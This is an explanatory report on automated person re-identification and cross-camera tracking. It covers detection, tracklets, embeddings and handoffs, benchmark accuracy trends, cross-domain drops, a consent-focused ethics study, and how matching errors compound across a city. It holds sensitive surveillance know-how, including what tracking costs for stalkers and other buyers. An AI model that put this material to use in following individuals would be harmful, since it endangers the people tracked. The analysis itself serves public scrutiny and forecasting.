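# When automated tracking of people across city cameras becomes cheap: the evidence and the forecasts

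## How cross-camera tracking works and what "cheap" means

Cross-camera tracking uses software to follow a person from one camera's view to the next and combine the sightings into one route. It relies on person re-identification (re-ID), which matches images of the same person from different cameras, usually by clothing and body shape, without needing a name. Police officers have done this by eye for as long as they have had recordings. Software reduces the labour, which changes who can afford to track people and how many people they can track. Whether a buyer can afford to do this across a whole city depends on how much work each camera creates and how many mistakes the buyer can tolerate.

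### One walk past ten cameras

For example, a woman in a green coat might walk home from a railway station. Ten cameras record her, one at the ticket gates and the rest along shopping streets, in an underpass and at road junctions. Most of them are separated by stretches that no camera covers. The system should turn the ten separate video streams, which also show thousands of other people, into one route that links her ten appearances.

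Tracking begins with a neural network that detects people and draws a box around each one in every camera's frames. This has to happen many times a second, all day, on every camera, so engineers look for ways to run the detector less often. *Edge Assisted Multi-Camera Vehicle Tracking Framework for Real-Time and Scalable Deployment* (Lin, Lockyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for tracking cars, which involves much the same steps as tracking people. A simple motion filter lets the detector run only when enough pixels change. Detection errors can carry over into later steps. In *Person detection and re-identification in open-world settings*, Brkljač and Brkljač (2025) tested a low-cost camera with a built-in AI chip in a shop. Certain arrangements of objects triggered a false detection, and the system kept re-identifying the non-existent person in the frames that followed.

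Next the software joins the boxes within one camera's view into a tracklet, one person's unbroken path through that view. It predicts where each box will be in the next frame and pairs it with the box that appears there. This works well until the woman passes behind a parked van and her tracklet breaks in two. Lin and colleagues rejoin such fragments only when the time gap, the distance and the difference in appearance are all within tight limits. They reason that a wrong join permanently corrupts the identity's history, while a missed join does less harm.

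Each tracklet then gets an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the images. The network is trained to produce similar lists for images of the same person and dissimilar lists for images of different people. The list contains from a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, according to *Object Re-identification (Re-ID)*, a glossary entry from Ultralytics, a company that sells detection software. Lin and colleagues use 2,048 numbers and average them over a tracklet, giving more weight to the frames in which the detector was more confident. A small computer near the camera does all this and sends the numbers, positions and times, but not the video, to a central server.

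The server compares the new embedding with the gallery, the store of embeddings from earlier sightings. In the formal definition that *Evolution of ReID* (2025) gives, the best match g* for a query image q is the gallery image with the smallest distance to it:

g* = argmin d( f(q), f(gᵢ) )

where f(·) is the embedding and d a measure of distance. There is a catch in this formula. Some image is always the nearest, even if the woman has never passed a camera before. A working system therefore needs a threshold: if the best match falls short of it, the system opens a new identity. Set the threshold too loosely and her route swallows other women in green coats. Set it too strictly and she splits into several people, which is what happened to Brkljač and Brkljač when someone turned round or left the scene and came back.

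A system can also leave a sighting unresolved. *CoWeave* (2026), a recent tracker, assigns a penalty of 1 for giving someone the wrong existing identity, 0.5 for creating an unnecessary new label, and 0.35 for leaving the sighting unresolved. For a single sighting considered alone, attaching an existing identity with probability p of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − p, which is below 0.35 only when p is above 0.65. Different penalties would change this threshold, and a police force worried about false accusations should want it much higher.

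### Handoffs, street layout and anchors

The woman now walks out of camera four's view and, a minute later, into camera five's. Linking the two tracklets is called a handoff, and following her past ten cameras takes nine handoffs. *ReWorld-Track* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls the unwatched stretch between cameras a blind gap, and forecasts which camera she will reach next, when she should arrive and at which edge of the picture. The forecast gives a prior probability to each candidate and to the possibility that she has not appeared yet. The system multiplies each candidate's prior by how strongly their appearance favours a match, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.

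Some invented numbers show the effect. Camera five shows two women in green coats. Anna appears at about the forecast time and place, so her prior is 0.30. Beth comes from the wrong direction and much too early, so hers is 0.02. The remaining 0.68 is the probability that the target has not arrived yet. Beth looks more like the target, because her image favours a match by 20 to 1 and Anna's by 10 to 1. Multiplying each prior by its image ratio gives 3.0 for Anna and 0.4 for Beth, while "not arrived" stays at 0.68. These rescale to roughly 74%, 10% and 17%, so Anna leads because of her timing. Wu and colleagues' system would still accept her only if she cleared a threshold, and led the runner-up by a set margin, in two consecutive updates.

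A tracking system can reject some matches outright because they are physically impossible. *Detection Is Not the Finish Line* (Naeem, Katwal and colleagues, 2026) rules out any match that would put a person in two places at once or require them to move faster than a body can. Writing such rules by hand for every pair of cameras in a city would take a great deal of labour, and some would need rewriting whenever a camera moved. Lin and colleagues' system learns them from its own data. It clusters the points where tracklets begin and end to find each view's entrances and exits, pairs one camera's exits with the next camera's entrances, and estimates the spread of travel times from its most confident matches. This probably helps less with tracking pedestrians than cars, since pedestrians can stop along the way more freely than cars on a road.

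Layout and timing can't distinguish two people who walk together, a common situation. *CoWeave* gives a real example from a test dataset, in which two similarly dressed people reach a camera side by side, seen from behind, and an ordinary tracker swaps their identities. Knowing that they are a pair doesn't help, because either assignment of identities fits equally well. The tracker then stores one person's picture in the other's gallery file, so the error recurs at the next camera. *CoWeave* tries to limit such errors by letting later evidence change which person a stored picture is assigned to.

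The best way to repair a doubtful track is with an anchor, a strong identification such as a face, a number plate, a phone or a ticket. Mirjalili, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Centric Video Summarization via Hierarchical Fusion*, start a tracklet only from a clear face, then use clothing, body shape and position to maintain the identity while the face is out of sight. For vehicles, *VisionTraj* (2023) scores the plate and the car's appearance together, and uses appearance alone when something blocks the plate. In the green-coat case, the ticket gates are the most likely place to find an anchor, since people there face forward, close to the camera and in good light.

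### Linking sightings and attaching names

The difference between re-ID and face recognition matters for both law and engineering. Re-ID links sightings of the same person, such as one at the gates and a later one at the underpass, while face recognition names the person by comparing their face with a database of known people. A face stays much the same for years, but the camera has to see it fairly well. Clothing and body shape can be matched from behind and at low resolution, though Ultralytics estimates that they stay useful for only hours or a day. Researchers call re-ID short-term when people's clothes stay the same, and long-term or clothes-changing when they may not, which makes matching much harder.

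Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025), in *Emergent AI Surveillance*, point out that the cues used in re-ID can change over time and aren't unique to one person, but together they still single people out. When they reduced the images to upper-body clothing alone, the search kept about three-quarters of its score on one benchmark. They also found that software trained to find objects in video could re-identify people even when every person had been removed from its training data. A buyer could therefore acquire the ability to track people without buying a product meant for it. In their reading, re-ID probably falls outside the European legal category of biometric identification, although ordinary data protection rules still apply.

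The lack of a name protects people less than one might hope. A single face match at the ticket gates identifies the person in all ten sightings, including those that show only the back of a coat. Even without a face match, a route that ends at the same front door every evening nearly identifies the person.

### How researchers score a match

Research on re-ID mostly uses two scores. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top result is the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) runs from 0 to 100% and measures how high all the right images rank, not only the first one.

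Suppose the query is the woman at the ticket gates and the gallery holds five images, three of her and two of strangers. The software returns them in this order:

| Rank | Who is in the image | Right images so far | Precision at this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the woman | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | a stranger | 1 of 2 | (not counted) |
| 3 | the woman | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | a stranger | 2 of 4 | (not counted) |
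| 5 | the woman | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |

The top result is right, so this search counts as a rank-1 success. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each rank that holds a right image, which here is (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.76. The mAP is the mean of average precision over all queries. If a stranger came first, the woman second, third and fourth, and the other stranger last, rank-1 would change from success to failure, but average precision would fall only to (0.50 + 0.67 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.64. The mAP is therefore more useful for finding someone's whole route, while rank-1 matters more to a user who acts on the top result alone.

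Both scores assume that the right person is somewhere in the gallery, but on a street she usually is not. Open-set tests therefore include searches for people who are absent. *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification* (2026), for example, treats a random fifth of the identities as absent, repeats the draw ten times, and reports how often the software misses someone who is present when false matches are limited to 1% of the searches for absent people. For whole routes, IDF1 measures how much of each person's path the tracker assigns to the right identity, and HOTA combines how well it finds people with how well it links them. *CoWeave* also counts how many arrivals stay correct through the next thirty observations, on the grounds that such totals hide what happens at an individual handoff.

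### Three levels of use

The least demanding use of cross-camera tracking is retrospective search, which means finding one person's movements in stored video after the event. The software only has to produce a good shortlist. For faces, the *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, describes a search that returns a fixed number of candidates with no minimum match score, and a human always reviews them. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), written for the British Home Office, assumes lists of up to 200 candidates for police searches, typically judged by more than one officer. The same approach works for clothing, because a correct image in twelfth place is still useful and an officer can reject a wrong one in a few seconds. The buyer can also limit the computing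 to the relevant hours and streets and run it overnight.

Watch-list following means following a limited list of people live as they move between cameras. Almost no one who passes is on the list, so, as NIST notes, most searches should return no match. The operator must set a high threshold to limit false alarms, but this also causes more misses. If 50,000 strangers walk past in a day, one false alarm per thousand searches would send officers after fifty of them. Watch-list following therefore needs much better accuracy than producing a shortlist does. It also costs more, because every camera the target might reach has to run live, with staff on duty to respond.

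Whole-population tracking, which means keeping a continuous track of everyone the cameras see, removes the remaining protections against error. Each time someone appears on a camera, the software must decide which existing track they belong to, if any. No investigator supplies a good starting picture, and there are far too many decisions for people to check. If the software swaps two people, both their routes are wrong. IARPA's *Video Linking and Intelligence from Non-Collaborative Sensors*, a US intelligence research programme, has a similar aim. It seeks to link people and vehicles, and eventually all objects, across footage from cameras the software knows nothing about in advance, and to place them on one map.

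Lin and colleagues observe that the work within each camera's view grows in proportion to the number of cameras, while the work of matching between cameras grows with its square. Ten cameras make 45 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. If each camera is compared only with its four neighbours, a thousand cameras make 2,000 pairs, so knowing the street layout saves money as well as preventing errors. But the ranking of the three levels by cost assumes the same number of cameras. A shopping centre that tracks every visitor across forty cameras may well spend less than a city that follows ten suspects across ten thousand.

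### What "cheap" means

Cost per camera-year is everything spent to run one camera and analyse its video for a year, with purchases spread over their working life. If a buyer spends P on cameras, computers and installation that last L years, and R each year on electricity, network links, storage, licences, repairs and staff, then for N cameras

cost per camera-year = (P / L + R) / N

The yearly bill is N times that figure. Tracking is affordable for a buyer when the bill fits within what that buyer could plausibly spend on it in a year. Calling tracking "cheap" therefore requires specifying the buyer, the level of use, the number of cameras and the error rate. The error rate matters because if a system saves on computing but doubles the false candidates, the buyer has to pay people to check them, or police stop more of the wrong people. Camera ownership also matters, because a buyer with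 a working network pays only for the analysis, while a newcomer also pays for poles, cables and permits.

Three kinds of buyer matter here. States, meaning police forces, city governments and intelligence services, have the largest budgets and can often use cameras they already own or can demand access to. Firms, such as retailers, landlords and transport operators, mostly watch their own premises and will pay as long as tracking earns or saves more than it costs. Criminals, whether stalkers or organised gangs, have little money and few cameras, so they depend on other people's feeds, but they may need to find only one person and can tolerate many wrong matches.

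## Laboratory benchmarks of matching people between cameras

Public benchmarks are the longest dated record of how well software matches people between cameras. A benchmark is a fixed collection of labelled images with a fixed scoring rule, so researchers can compare a score from 2019 with one from 2026. A forecaster could extrapolate the scores to estimate when matching will be good enough for a whole city, but the reliability of that estimate depends on whom the researchers filmed and how they score a search.

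### How researchers build a benchmark

The most widely used benchmark, Market-1501, dates from 2015. It contains 32,668 images of 1,501 people, taken by six cameras on the campus of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Each image is a cut-out of one person, 128 pixels high and 64 wide. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, rates it as easier than its main rival because the pictures are fairly sharp and the viewpoints clear.

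*Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking* (Fauzan, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes the test procedure. The software trains on 12,936 images of 751 people and is tested on the other 750, who do not appear in the training images. For each of 3,368 query images, it ranks a gallery of 15,913 images, including 2,798 distractors that match nobody. Scoring ignores any gallery image that shows the same person on the same camera as the query, because the software could otherwise do well by finding the next frame of the same video.

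Excluding distractors, the gallery holds about seventeen images of each test person. Even after the scorer skips those from the query's own camera, a dozen or so correct matches usually remain, and a search counts as a rank-1 success if any one of them is ranked first. Someone following a person down a street often has only one new sighting to match, and it may be a poor one.

The recordings are also short. According to *CHIRLA* (2025), which introduces a longer-term dataset, the standard collections rarely label a person again in a later session, and MARS, a video benchmark, shows each person for only a few seconds. People therefore wear the same clothes in nearly every pair of images. *When Person Re-identification Meets Changing Clothes* (2020) warned early on that software trained on such data can learn to recognize the clothes rather than the person.

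The standard benchmarks have 6 to 15 cameras, compared with hundreds in real systems, because labelling gets harder with every camera added, according to *Adversarial Pairwise Reverse Attention for Camera Performance Imbalance in Person Re-identification* (2022). MSMT17, at the top of that range, has 126,441 images of 4,101 people, taken by 15 indoor and outdoor cameras at different times and in different weather. *ENTIRe-ID* (Yıldız and Kasım, 2024) is larger, with 4.45 million images from 37 cameras.

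Most of the people in these datasets never agreed to be in them. Eight cameras at Duke University recorded students in 2014 for a dataset called DukeMTMC. Its owners withdrew it in June 2019 after press coverage, but copies kept circulating, according to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of machine-learning datasets. MSMT17 also disappeared from its original website. *Dynamic Template Initialization for Part-Aware Person Re-ID* (2022) avoids both datasets, so some series of scores have gaps for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

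### Same clothes

In 2019 the Chinese facial recognition company CloudWalk announced an mAP of 91.14% on Market-1501, ahead of results from Alibaba, Tencent and Microsoft, according to Biometric Update's *CloudWalk re-identification technology extends facial biometric tracking with improved accuracy*. The later scores below come from a comparison that Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) made for their own system, ReID-R, in *Thinking Before Matching*. The CUHK03 benchmark covers 1,467 people from a Hong Kong campus.

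| Year | Method | Market-1501 mAP | Market-1501 rank-1 | MSMT17 mAP | MSMT17 rank-1 | CUHK03 mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CloudWalk | 91.1% | – | – | – | – |
| 2020 | SAN | 88.0% | 96.1% | – | – | 76.4% |
| 2021 | TransReID | 86.8% | 94.4% | 61.0% | 81.8% | – |
| 2022 | PASS | 93.0% | 96.8% | 71.8% | 88.2% | – |
| 2023 | HumanBench | 89.5% | – | 69.1% | – | 77.7% |
| 2024 | IRM | 92.3% | 96.2% | 71.9% | 86.2% | 83.3% |
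| 2026 | ReID-R | 92.5% | 96.5% | 69.3% | 86.8% | 85.6% |

PASS, a method from 2022, has the highest Market-1501 score in the comparison, at 93.0% mAP and 96.8% rank-1. ReID-R's rank-1 score is 0.3 points lower, a difference of about ten of the 3,368 queries. Most of the improvement on this benchmark happened before 2020. Scores on MSMT17 have also been flat since 2022, but at about 72% mAP, well below the maximum.

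ReID-R shows that a general AI model adds little at this stage. A conventional network first ranks the gallery. A vision-language model then compares the query with each of the top five candidates, writes out its reasoning about clothes, bags and posture, and moves the ones it accepts to the front. It can't recover a correct image that the first network ranked sixth or lower. Zhang and colleagues started from an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reached 92.4% mAP on Market-1501 before any special training. Their training added 0.1 points there and 1.6 on CUHK03. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model from 2025, did worse in the same role, with 91.4% on Market-1501 and 78.0% on CUHK03, partly because it treated things like the colour of a bicycle as evidence of identity. Newer models may do better, but scores on Market-1501 are already too high to show much improvement.

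Knowing where and when each picture was taken helps more. Fauzan and colleagues trained an ordinary network in about fifteen minutes on one consumer graphics card and got 94.3% rank-1 and 86.2% mAP. They then adjusted each match score based on which cameras took the two images and how much time passed between them, an approach similar to the travel-time forecasts that Wu and colleagues use for handoffs. This raised rank-1 to 98.4% and increased mAP by 5.6 points.

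The researchers then tested how much of that gain came from real information about when people move between cameras. The scoring rule removes correct images from the query's own camera but keeps images of other people, so every remaining image from that camera is wrong. Software that simply ranks all of them lower gains 2.2 points of mAP without learning anything about people. The other 3.4 points disappeared when the researchers shuffled the time stamps in the training data, so they came from real timing information. Most of those points came from easy cases. mAP rose by 14.6 points when all the correct images were in the same recording as the query, but when none were, the timing information alone lowered it by half a point.

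The gain also shrank as the image matching improved, from 11.9 points with a half-trained model to 5.6 with the finished one, and it would probably be even smaller when added to PASS. Travel times learned on one camera network may not hold on another, and here the training and test recordings came from the same session.

### Changed clothes

Scores fall a long way when people change their clothes. Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks, and *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives their sizes. PRCC has 221 people, each in two outfits, on three cameras. LTCC has only 152 people, but some of them wear as many as fourteen outfits. DeepChange is the closest to city conditions, with 1,121 people on 17 outdoor cameras that belong to a working surveillance system.

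In *MINER*, Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026) compare their method with 17 others published since 2022. The table gives each year's best score from this comparison, so the figures in one row can come from different methods.

| Year | PRCC rank-1 | LTCC rank-1 | LTCC mAP | DeepChange rank-1 | DeepChange mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57.7% | 40.1% | 18.0% | 54.0% | 19.0% |
| 2023 | 70.4% | 47.5% | 25.5% | 53.5% | 18.7% |
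| 2024 | 64.3% | 47.4% | 24.4% | 56.7% | 20.8% |
| 2025 | 74.3% | 58.2% | 31.6% | 52.4% | 19.0% |
| 2026 | 74.5% | 60.9% | 34.4% | 66.8% | 27.7% |

CAL, a much-cited method from 2022, scored 55.2% rank-1 on PRCC, and the best score has risen almost twenty points since then. The best mAP on LTCC has nearly doubled. On DeepChange, results barely improved for three years, then rose about seven points in 2026. Even so, an mAP of 27.7% means that most images of a person rank below many images of strangers.

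MINER further trains an existing network on deliberately difficult examples. Each batch contains different people who look alike and pictures of the same person in outfits that look as different as possible. The network must learn to tell the look-alikes apart while still matching each person across outfits. This requires labels for each outfit and at least two outfits per person, which nobody has for the general public.

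It is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from better methods, because the underlying networks changed too. The 2022 entries use ResNet-50, an image network from 2015, while most of the top entries since 2025 start from a far larger network trained on huge collections of web images. One of the 2025 methods, DIFFER, scores 31.6% mAP on LTCC with the large network. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, it scores 15.6% with a smaller one, which is below CAL. On PRCC, however, the 74.3% from 2025 came from a method that still uses ResNet-50. On LTCC, at least, much of the trend seems to come from general progress in computer vision, and scores could jump again when a better general network appears.

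Scores also depend heavily on who ran the test. Nir and colleagues report 17.5% rank-1 on PRCC for CLIP-ReID, a popular network, and explain that it had not been trained to handle changes of clothes. Xiao and colleagues ran the published CLIP-ReID code and got 61.5%.

An investigator usually doesn't know whether the suspect has changed. Xiao and colleagues built one model for all three situations and tested it in each:

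| Test | PRCC rank-1 | PRCC mAP | LTCC rank-1 | LTCC mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same clothes | 100% | 99.5% | 89.2% | 75.4% |
| Changed clothes | 68.0% | 60.0% | 53.6% | 27.2% |
| Some images of each | 99.6% | 82.7% | 81.3% | 49.3% |

The rank-1 score in the bottom row is misleading on its own. On PRCC the software almost always ranks a correct image first because the gallery includes one of the person in the same clothes, but images of the person in other clothes can rank much lower. A detective tracing the person's whole route needs those images too. The user can also tell the model whether to expect a change of clothes. The wrong setting lowered rank-1 by 5.6 points on PRCC when people had changed, and by 2.1 points on LTCC when they had not.

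### From above and from far away

Drone cameras could fill the gaps between fixed cameras, so their accuracy affects how many cameras a buyer needs. *VReID-XFD* (Hambarde, Proença and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to match people in drone video. The organisers filmed 371 people on seven university campuses in Portugal, Turkey, Angola and India. Each person first walked for twenty seconds in front of a good camera on the ground. Drones then recorded them outdoors in two sessions, in different outfits, from heights of 5.8 to 120 metres and distances of up to 120 metres.

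Ten teams entered, and one won every category. The winner scored 43.9% mAP and 37.8% rank-1 when searching ground-level footage for a person seen from a drone, and 20.1% mAP when matching one drone view with another. The strongest existing method that the organisers ran for comparison scored 41.6% mAP on the drone-to-ground search, so the best of hundreds of submissions improved on it by about two points.

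Height reduced accuracy the most. Averaged over the teams, mAP for drone-to-ground searches fell from 33.2% at low altitude to 17.7% at the highest, and for drone-to-drone searches from 23.1% to 6.6%. At the highest altitudes a person is only a few pixels tall, so the software has little more than overall colour and a rough outline to work with. Hambarde and colleagues expected scores of 10 to 15% when the camera was very high, directly overhead and at long range, which they consider close to random for a large gallery.

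The overhead angle alone is much less of a problem. In a separate 2026 competition, MINER reached 99.8% rank-1 accuracy with sensors mounted above people's heads and no faces in view. The sensors were close, and people kept the same clothes. A shop with ceiling cameras is in a far better position to match people than a police force with a drone at 100 metres.

### Cameras the software has never seen

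Every result described so far came from software trained and tested on the same collection. The test used different people but the same cameras, streets, light and season. Nir and colleagues, for instance, trained a separate model for each benchmark. A city that buys a finished product gets software trained on data from elsewhere.

*Benchmarking Person Re-Identification Datasets and Approaches for Practical Real-World Implementations*, by Huaman, Sumari and colleagues, describes how differences in ethnicity, clothing, weather and architecture lower accuracy in new cities. Balasubramanian measured the drop in accuracy. The table shows results for one network, CLIP-ReID, after training on MSMT17.

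| Test set | What it contains | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 | the 15 cameras it trained on | 66.2% |
| DukeMTMC | US campus, 8 cameras | 58.3% |
| Market-1501 | Beijing campus, 6 cameras | 50.6% |
| PKU-ReID | another Beijing campus, outdoors | 43.7% |
| CUHK03 | Hong Kong campus | 39.8% |
| GRID | underground station, 8 cameras | 38.6% |
| LaST | varied scenes, day and night | 16.3% |
| IUST | Iranian dataset, modest dress | 13.9% |
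| Celeb-ReID | press photographs of celebrities | 7.9% |

This network scored about forty points lower on Market-1501 than the best systems trained on that dataset. OSNet, a much smaller network, scored 83.6% on Market-1501 and 3.4% on MSMT17. Balasubramanian lists MSMT17 as the training set for both networks, but OSNet's scores make sense only if it was trained on Market-1501, as the paper's discussion implies. The direction of the result is the same either way.

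*IUST_PersonReId* (2024), which introduced the Iranian dataset, gives a likely explanation for the low score on it. Software trained on American, European and East Asian crowds loses accuracy where many people dress modestly and many women wear the hijab. If the software relies mostly on clothing, it has little information for telling apart people who dress alike. Winter coats and school uniforms should cause a milder version of the same problem elsewhere.

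### The Hamburg study

Researchers have long defended re-ID datasets, despite the lack of consent, by arguing that they make useful software possible. Pranav A's study at the University of Hamburg, for the AI ethics conference AIES 2026, tested this defence on pedestrian tracking, the job for which the footage was originally collected. Wrobel (2026) summarises the study in *Questioning the Effectiveness of Person Re-Identification Datasets*. It compared networks with re-ID training against a general pretrained encoder, which had learned from ordinary images and never from a re-ID dataset. Re-ID training brought no improvement across eight architectures and three pedestrian-tracking benchmarks. Pooling five re-ID datasets into one larger training set made no difference.

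The study also found that a person's clothing colour was far easier to read from the networks' embeddings than their identity. Different people wearing the same colour produced three to five times as many false matches. Pranav A calls colour a shortcut, a feature that happens to work on the training data and replaces what the network was supposed to learn. The study concludes that nobody should build these datasets, because no benefit remains to weigh against the violation of consent.

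The finding about colour fits Pathak's (2025) results in *Colors See Colors Ignore*. Colour embeddings matched clothing labels closely enough to replace them in training. Teaching a network to disregard colour then raised rank-1 accuracy by 5.0 points on PRCC and 2.9 on LTCC, which implies that the network had been relying on colour instead of better cues.

The finding about tracking is harder to reconcile with the benchmarks. In Balasubramanian's test, general encoders without re-ID training performed very poorly. Meta's DINOv2 scored between 0.3 and 4.7% mAP across the nine datasets, while CLIP-ReID's best score was 66.2%. Both results can be right because the tasks differ. A tracker within one camera view usually chooses among the few people near a predicted position, and almost any sensible description of their appearance will separate them. A search across cameras has to pick one person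 out of thousands, from another angle and in different light, and re-ID training matters a great deal for that.

*Does Appearance Help?* (2026) reports that networks trained on Market-1501 lost 25 to 30 points of mAP on KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded from a moving car, probably because the people in it are smaller and more often half hidden. Re-ID training may lose much of its advantage on such footage.

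The study is strong evidence against one claimed use of the datasets, but weaker evidence against their use in the handoff, matching a person from one camera to the next, which matters most for following someone through a city. Its ethical conclusion depends on the datasets having no benefit anywhere, and it tested only tracking. A slightly uncomfortable implication for forecasts is that a buyer who wants to follow people within a shop or a square may not need re-ID data at all. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that search software trained without any images of people could still single them out.

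### What a trend line can support in a forecast

The flat line on Market-1501 is fairly firm evidence that, with the same clothes, decent pictures, a few cameras and local training data, software has been able to put the right person at or near the top of a list since about 2019. For a buyer in those conditions, the date when tracking becomes affordable now depends on cost rather than accuracy. The line can't show whether matching in harder conditions is still improving, because the best systems fail only about one query in thirty on this test, which leaves almost no room for scores to rise.

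I take these series as evidence that matching people across changes of clothes is improving but remains far from reliable, and I would not use them to forecast a date. The best PRCC scores for 2022 and 2026 imply a gain of 4.2 points a year, which would bring rank-1 accuracy to 95% late in 2030. Starting from 2023 instead gives 1.4 points a year and a date around 2041, and nothing in the data favours one starting year over the other. Extrapolating from DeepChange would be even less reliable, because nearly all of its gain came in a single year.

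Accuracy also falls as the gallery grows. If one stranger's image in every 300,000 looks more like the target than her own best picture does, a gallery as large as Market-1501's would contain such an image in about one search in twenty, which is consistent with a rank-1 score of about 95%. A thousand cameras that each record 5,000 passers-by a day produce five million tracklets, and about seventeen of those would be strangers who rank ahead of her. The same software's first answer would then nearly always be wrong. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, propose a formula for this kind of decline to explain why identification systems do well in the laboratory and fail in use. Limiting a search to nearby cameras and plausible times shrinks the gallery again, so timing evidence helps a city more than the few points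 it adds on Market-1501 suggest.

Rank-1 and mAP assume a closed list of people and depend only on the order of the results. Two systems with the same mAP can therefore raise very different numbers of false alarms when the person never passed the camera, and a false match rate can't be calculated from either score. A trend in mAP is directly relevant to retrospective search, much less relevant to live watch-list following, and even less relevant to whole-population tracking.

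A forecast should start from a higher accuracy if the buyer can train the software on images from its own cameras. The network that Fauzan and colleagues used needed only fifteen minutes of computing, but it also needed 12,936 labelled images of 751 people who had walked past those same six cameras. A city force with staff and footage could produce a similar set, and could hope for around 70% mAP, as on MSMT17, when people have not changed clothes. A buyer who installs a finished product without training it locally should expect scores closer to the 39 to 58% that CLIP-ReID achieved on unfamiliar campuses and in the underground station.

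## How matching errors add up across a city

Someone who crosses a city walks past dozens of cameras, so a system that follows her has to get many matches right in a row. Even a small error rate per match adds up quickly. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of the effect, and tests of complete tracking systems show where that estimate is wrong.

### A route as a chain of handoffs

Let p be the probability that one handoff succeeds. If handoffs succeed or fail independently, the system tracks the woman in the green coat through n handoffs with probability pⁿ.

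| Success per handoff (p) | 5 handoffs | 20 handoffs | 50 handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

A commute with a change of trains could easily involve 20 handoffs between cameras. For a system to follow nine in ten such commutes without an error, p, the chance of a correct match at each handoff, has to be about 99.5%.

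Survival is a harsh measure, because a track that breaks at the nineteenth handoff still records most of the route. If every sighting counts equally, the expected share of the route before the first break is

(1 − pⁿ⁺¹) / ((n + 1)(1 − p))

For 20 handoffs this comes to 63% at p = 0.95, 91% at 0.99 and 99% at 0.999.

The formula also treats every failure alike, although a link to a stranger does more harm than a missed link because the resulting track still looks correct. A strict threshold avoids some false links but lowers p.

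Rank-1 accuracy on a benchmark can't simply be used as p, because it measures something else. A rank-1 accuracy of 96% on Market-1501 therefore doesn't mean that 44% of tracks survive 20 handoffs. *GRAP-MOT* (Socha, Marczyk and colleagues, 2025) points out that re-ID research compares a picture with a fixed gallery, while a tracker can't assume that such a gallery exists and must also keep identities consistent within each camera's view. A benchmark search also has about a dozen right answers, while a handoff may have only one, or none yet.

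Benchmarks also leave out the detector and the tracker, which can both fail before matching starts. Suppose the detector succeeds 98% of the time, the tracker 97% and the matching 97%. Then p is 92%, and only a fifth of tracks survive 20 handoffs. Other differences from the benchmarks raise p, since a handoff may involve a few dozen candidates instead of thousands of images, and a tracklet offers many frames to compare. Rank-1 accuracy can therefore be higher or lower than p, and only a test of the whole system can measure p.

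### Strangers who match by chance

The chain model estimates how often the system loses the right person, but a search can also return the wrong people. If the false match rate is f and the search covers N candidates, the expected number of false matches is f × N. At a rate of one in 100,000, a search of a million stored people returns ten false matches on average. Even if the software also finds the right person, she is one of about eleven matches. Only about one search in 22,000 would return no false matches.

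Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *TransFIRA+*, measured how many true matches are lost under a stricter threshold for faces filmed at long range. A standard face network accepted 43% of true pairs when they allowed one false match per thousand comparisons, and 8.5% when they allowed one per million. Giving more weight to the frames the network could recognise best raised the 8.5% to 60%, so better software reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it.

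Limits of time and place help far more, because they reduce N. In the earlier example of a thousand cameras with 5,000 passers-by each, a search of the day's five million sightings returns 50 strangers at a false match rate of one in 100,000. Suppose instead that the search covers only the four other cameras the woman could reach within ten minutes of leaving camera four at 17:10. If the 5,000 people are spread over sixteen hours, about five pass each camera per minute, so there are roughly 200 candidates. The expected number of false matches falls to 0.002 per search, or one in about 480 searches. With these limits, even software with a false match rate a hundred times higher would return only 0.2 strangers per search, compared with 50 for the better software without them.

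The benefit shrinks quickly once the system loses her. The number of cameras she could have reached grows roughly with the square of the time since the last sighting, and the amount of footage to search from each camera grows in proportion to that time, so the number of candidates grows roughly with the cube of that time. After an hour, the 200 candidates have become about 45,000. At one false match per thousand comparisons, that leaves about 45 strangers to rule out.

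An anchor, such as a face match at a ticket gate, restarts the chain, so a matching error spoils only the sightings up to the next anchor. It doesn't make an unbroken chain more likely. With p at 95% and an anchor at every fifth camera, the share of sightings that the system assigns correctly rises from 63% to 91%, about the same as raising p to 99% without anchors. An investigator working afterwards can also trace backwards from the next anchor. If she can tell which trace is right when the forward and backward ones disagree, she recovers about 99% of the sightings. These figures assume that the anchors are correct. A false face match restarts the chain with the wrong person, and it looks more reliable than a match on clothing.

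### One error leads to another

Both calculations treat errors as independent, but in a working system they aren't. Plumerai's *Making Multi-Camera ReID work when mistakes cascade* (2026) explains why from an engineer's point of view. Plumerai sells this kind of software and publishes no error rates in the post, so the post is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect.

Matching errors can start within a single camera's view. When two people cross, the tracker may swap their boxes, leaving pictures of both in one tracklet. The system averages these pictures into an embedding that describes neither person well, then either matches it to the wrong identity or opens a new one, and stores the result in the gallery. Every later sighting is compared with this slightly worse gallery. Such errors are usually noticed in face recognition, where two faces give clearly different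 embeddings, but they spread further when the system compares clothing, because two people in similar jackets don't give clearly different embeddings. Plumerai's engineers had to cut their tracker's rate of identity swaps to about half of what their face system needed.

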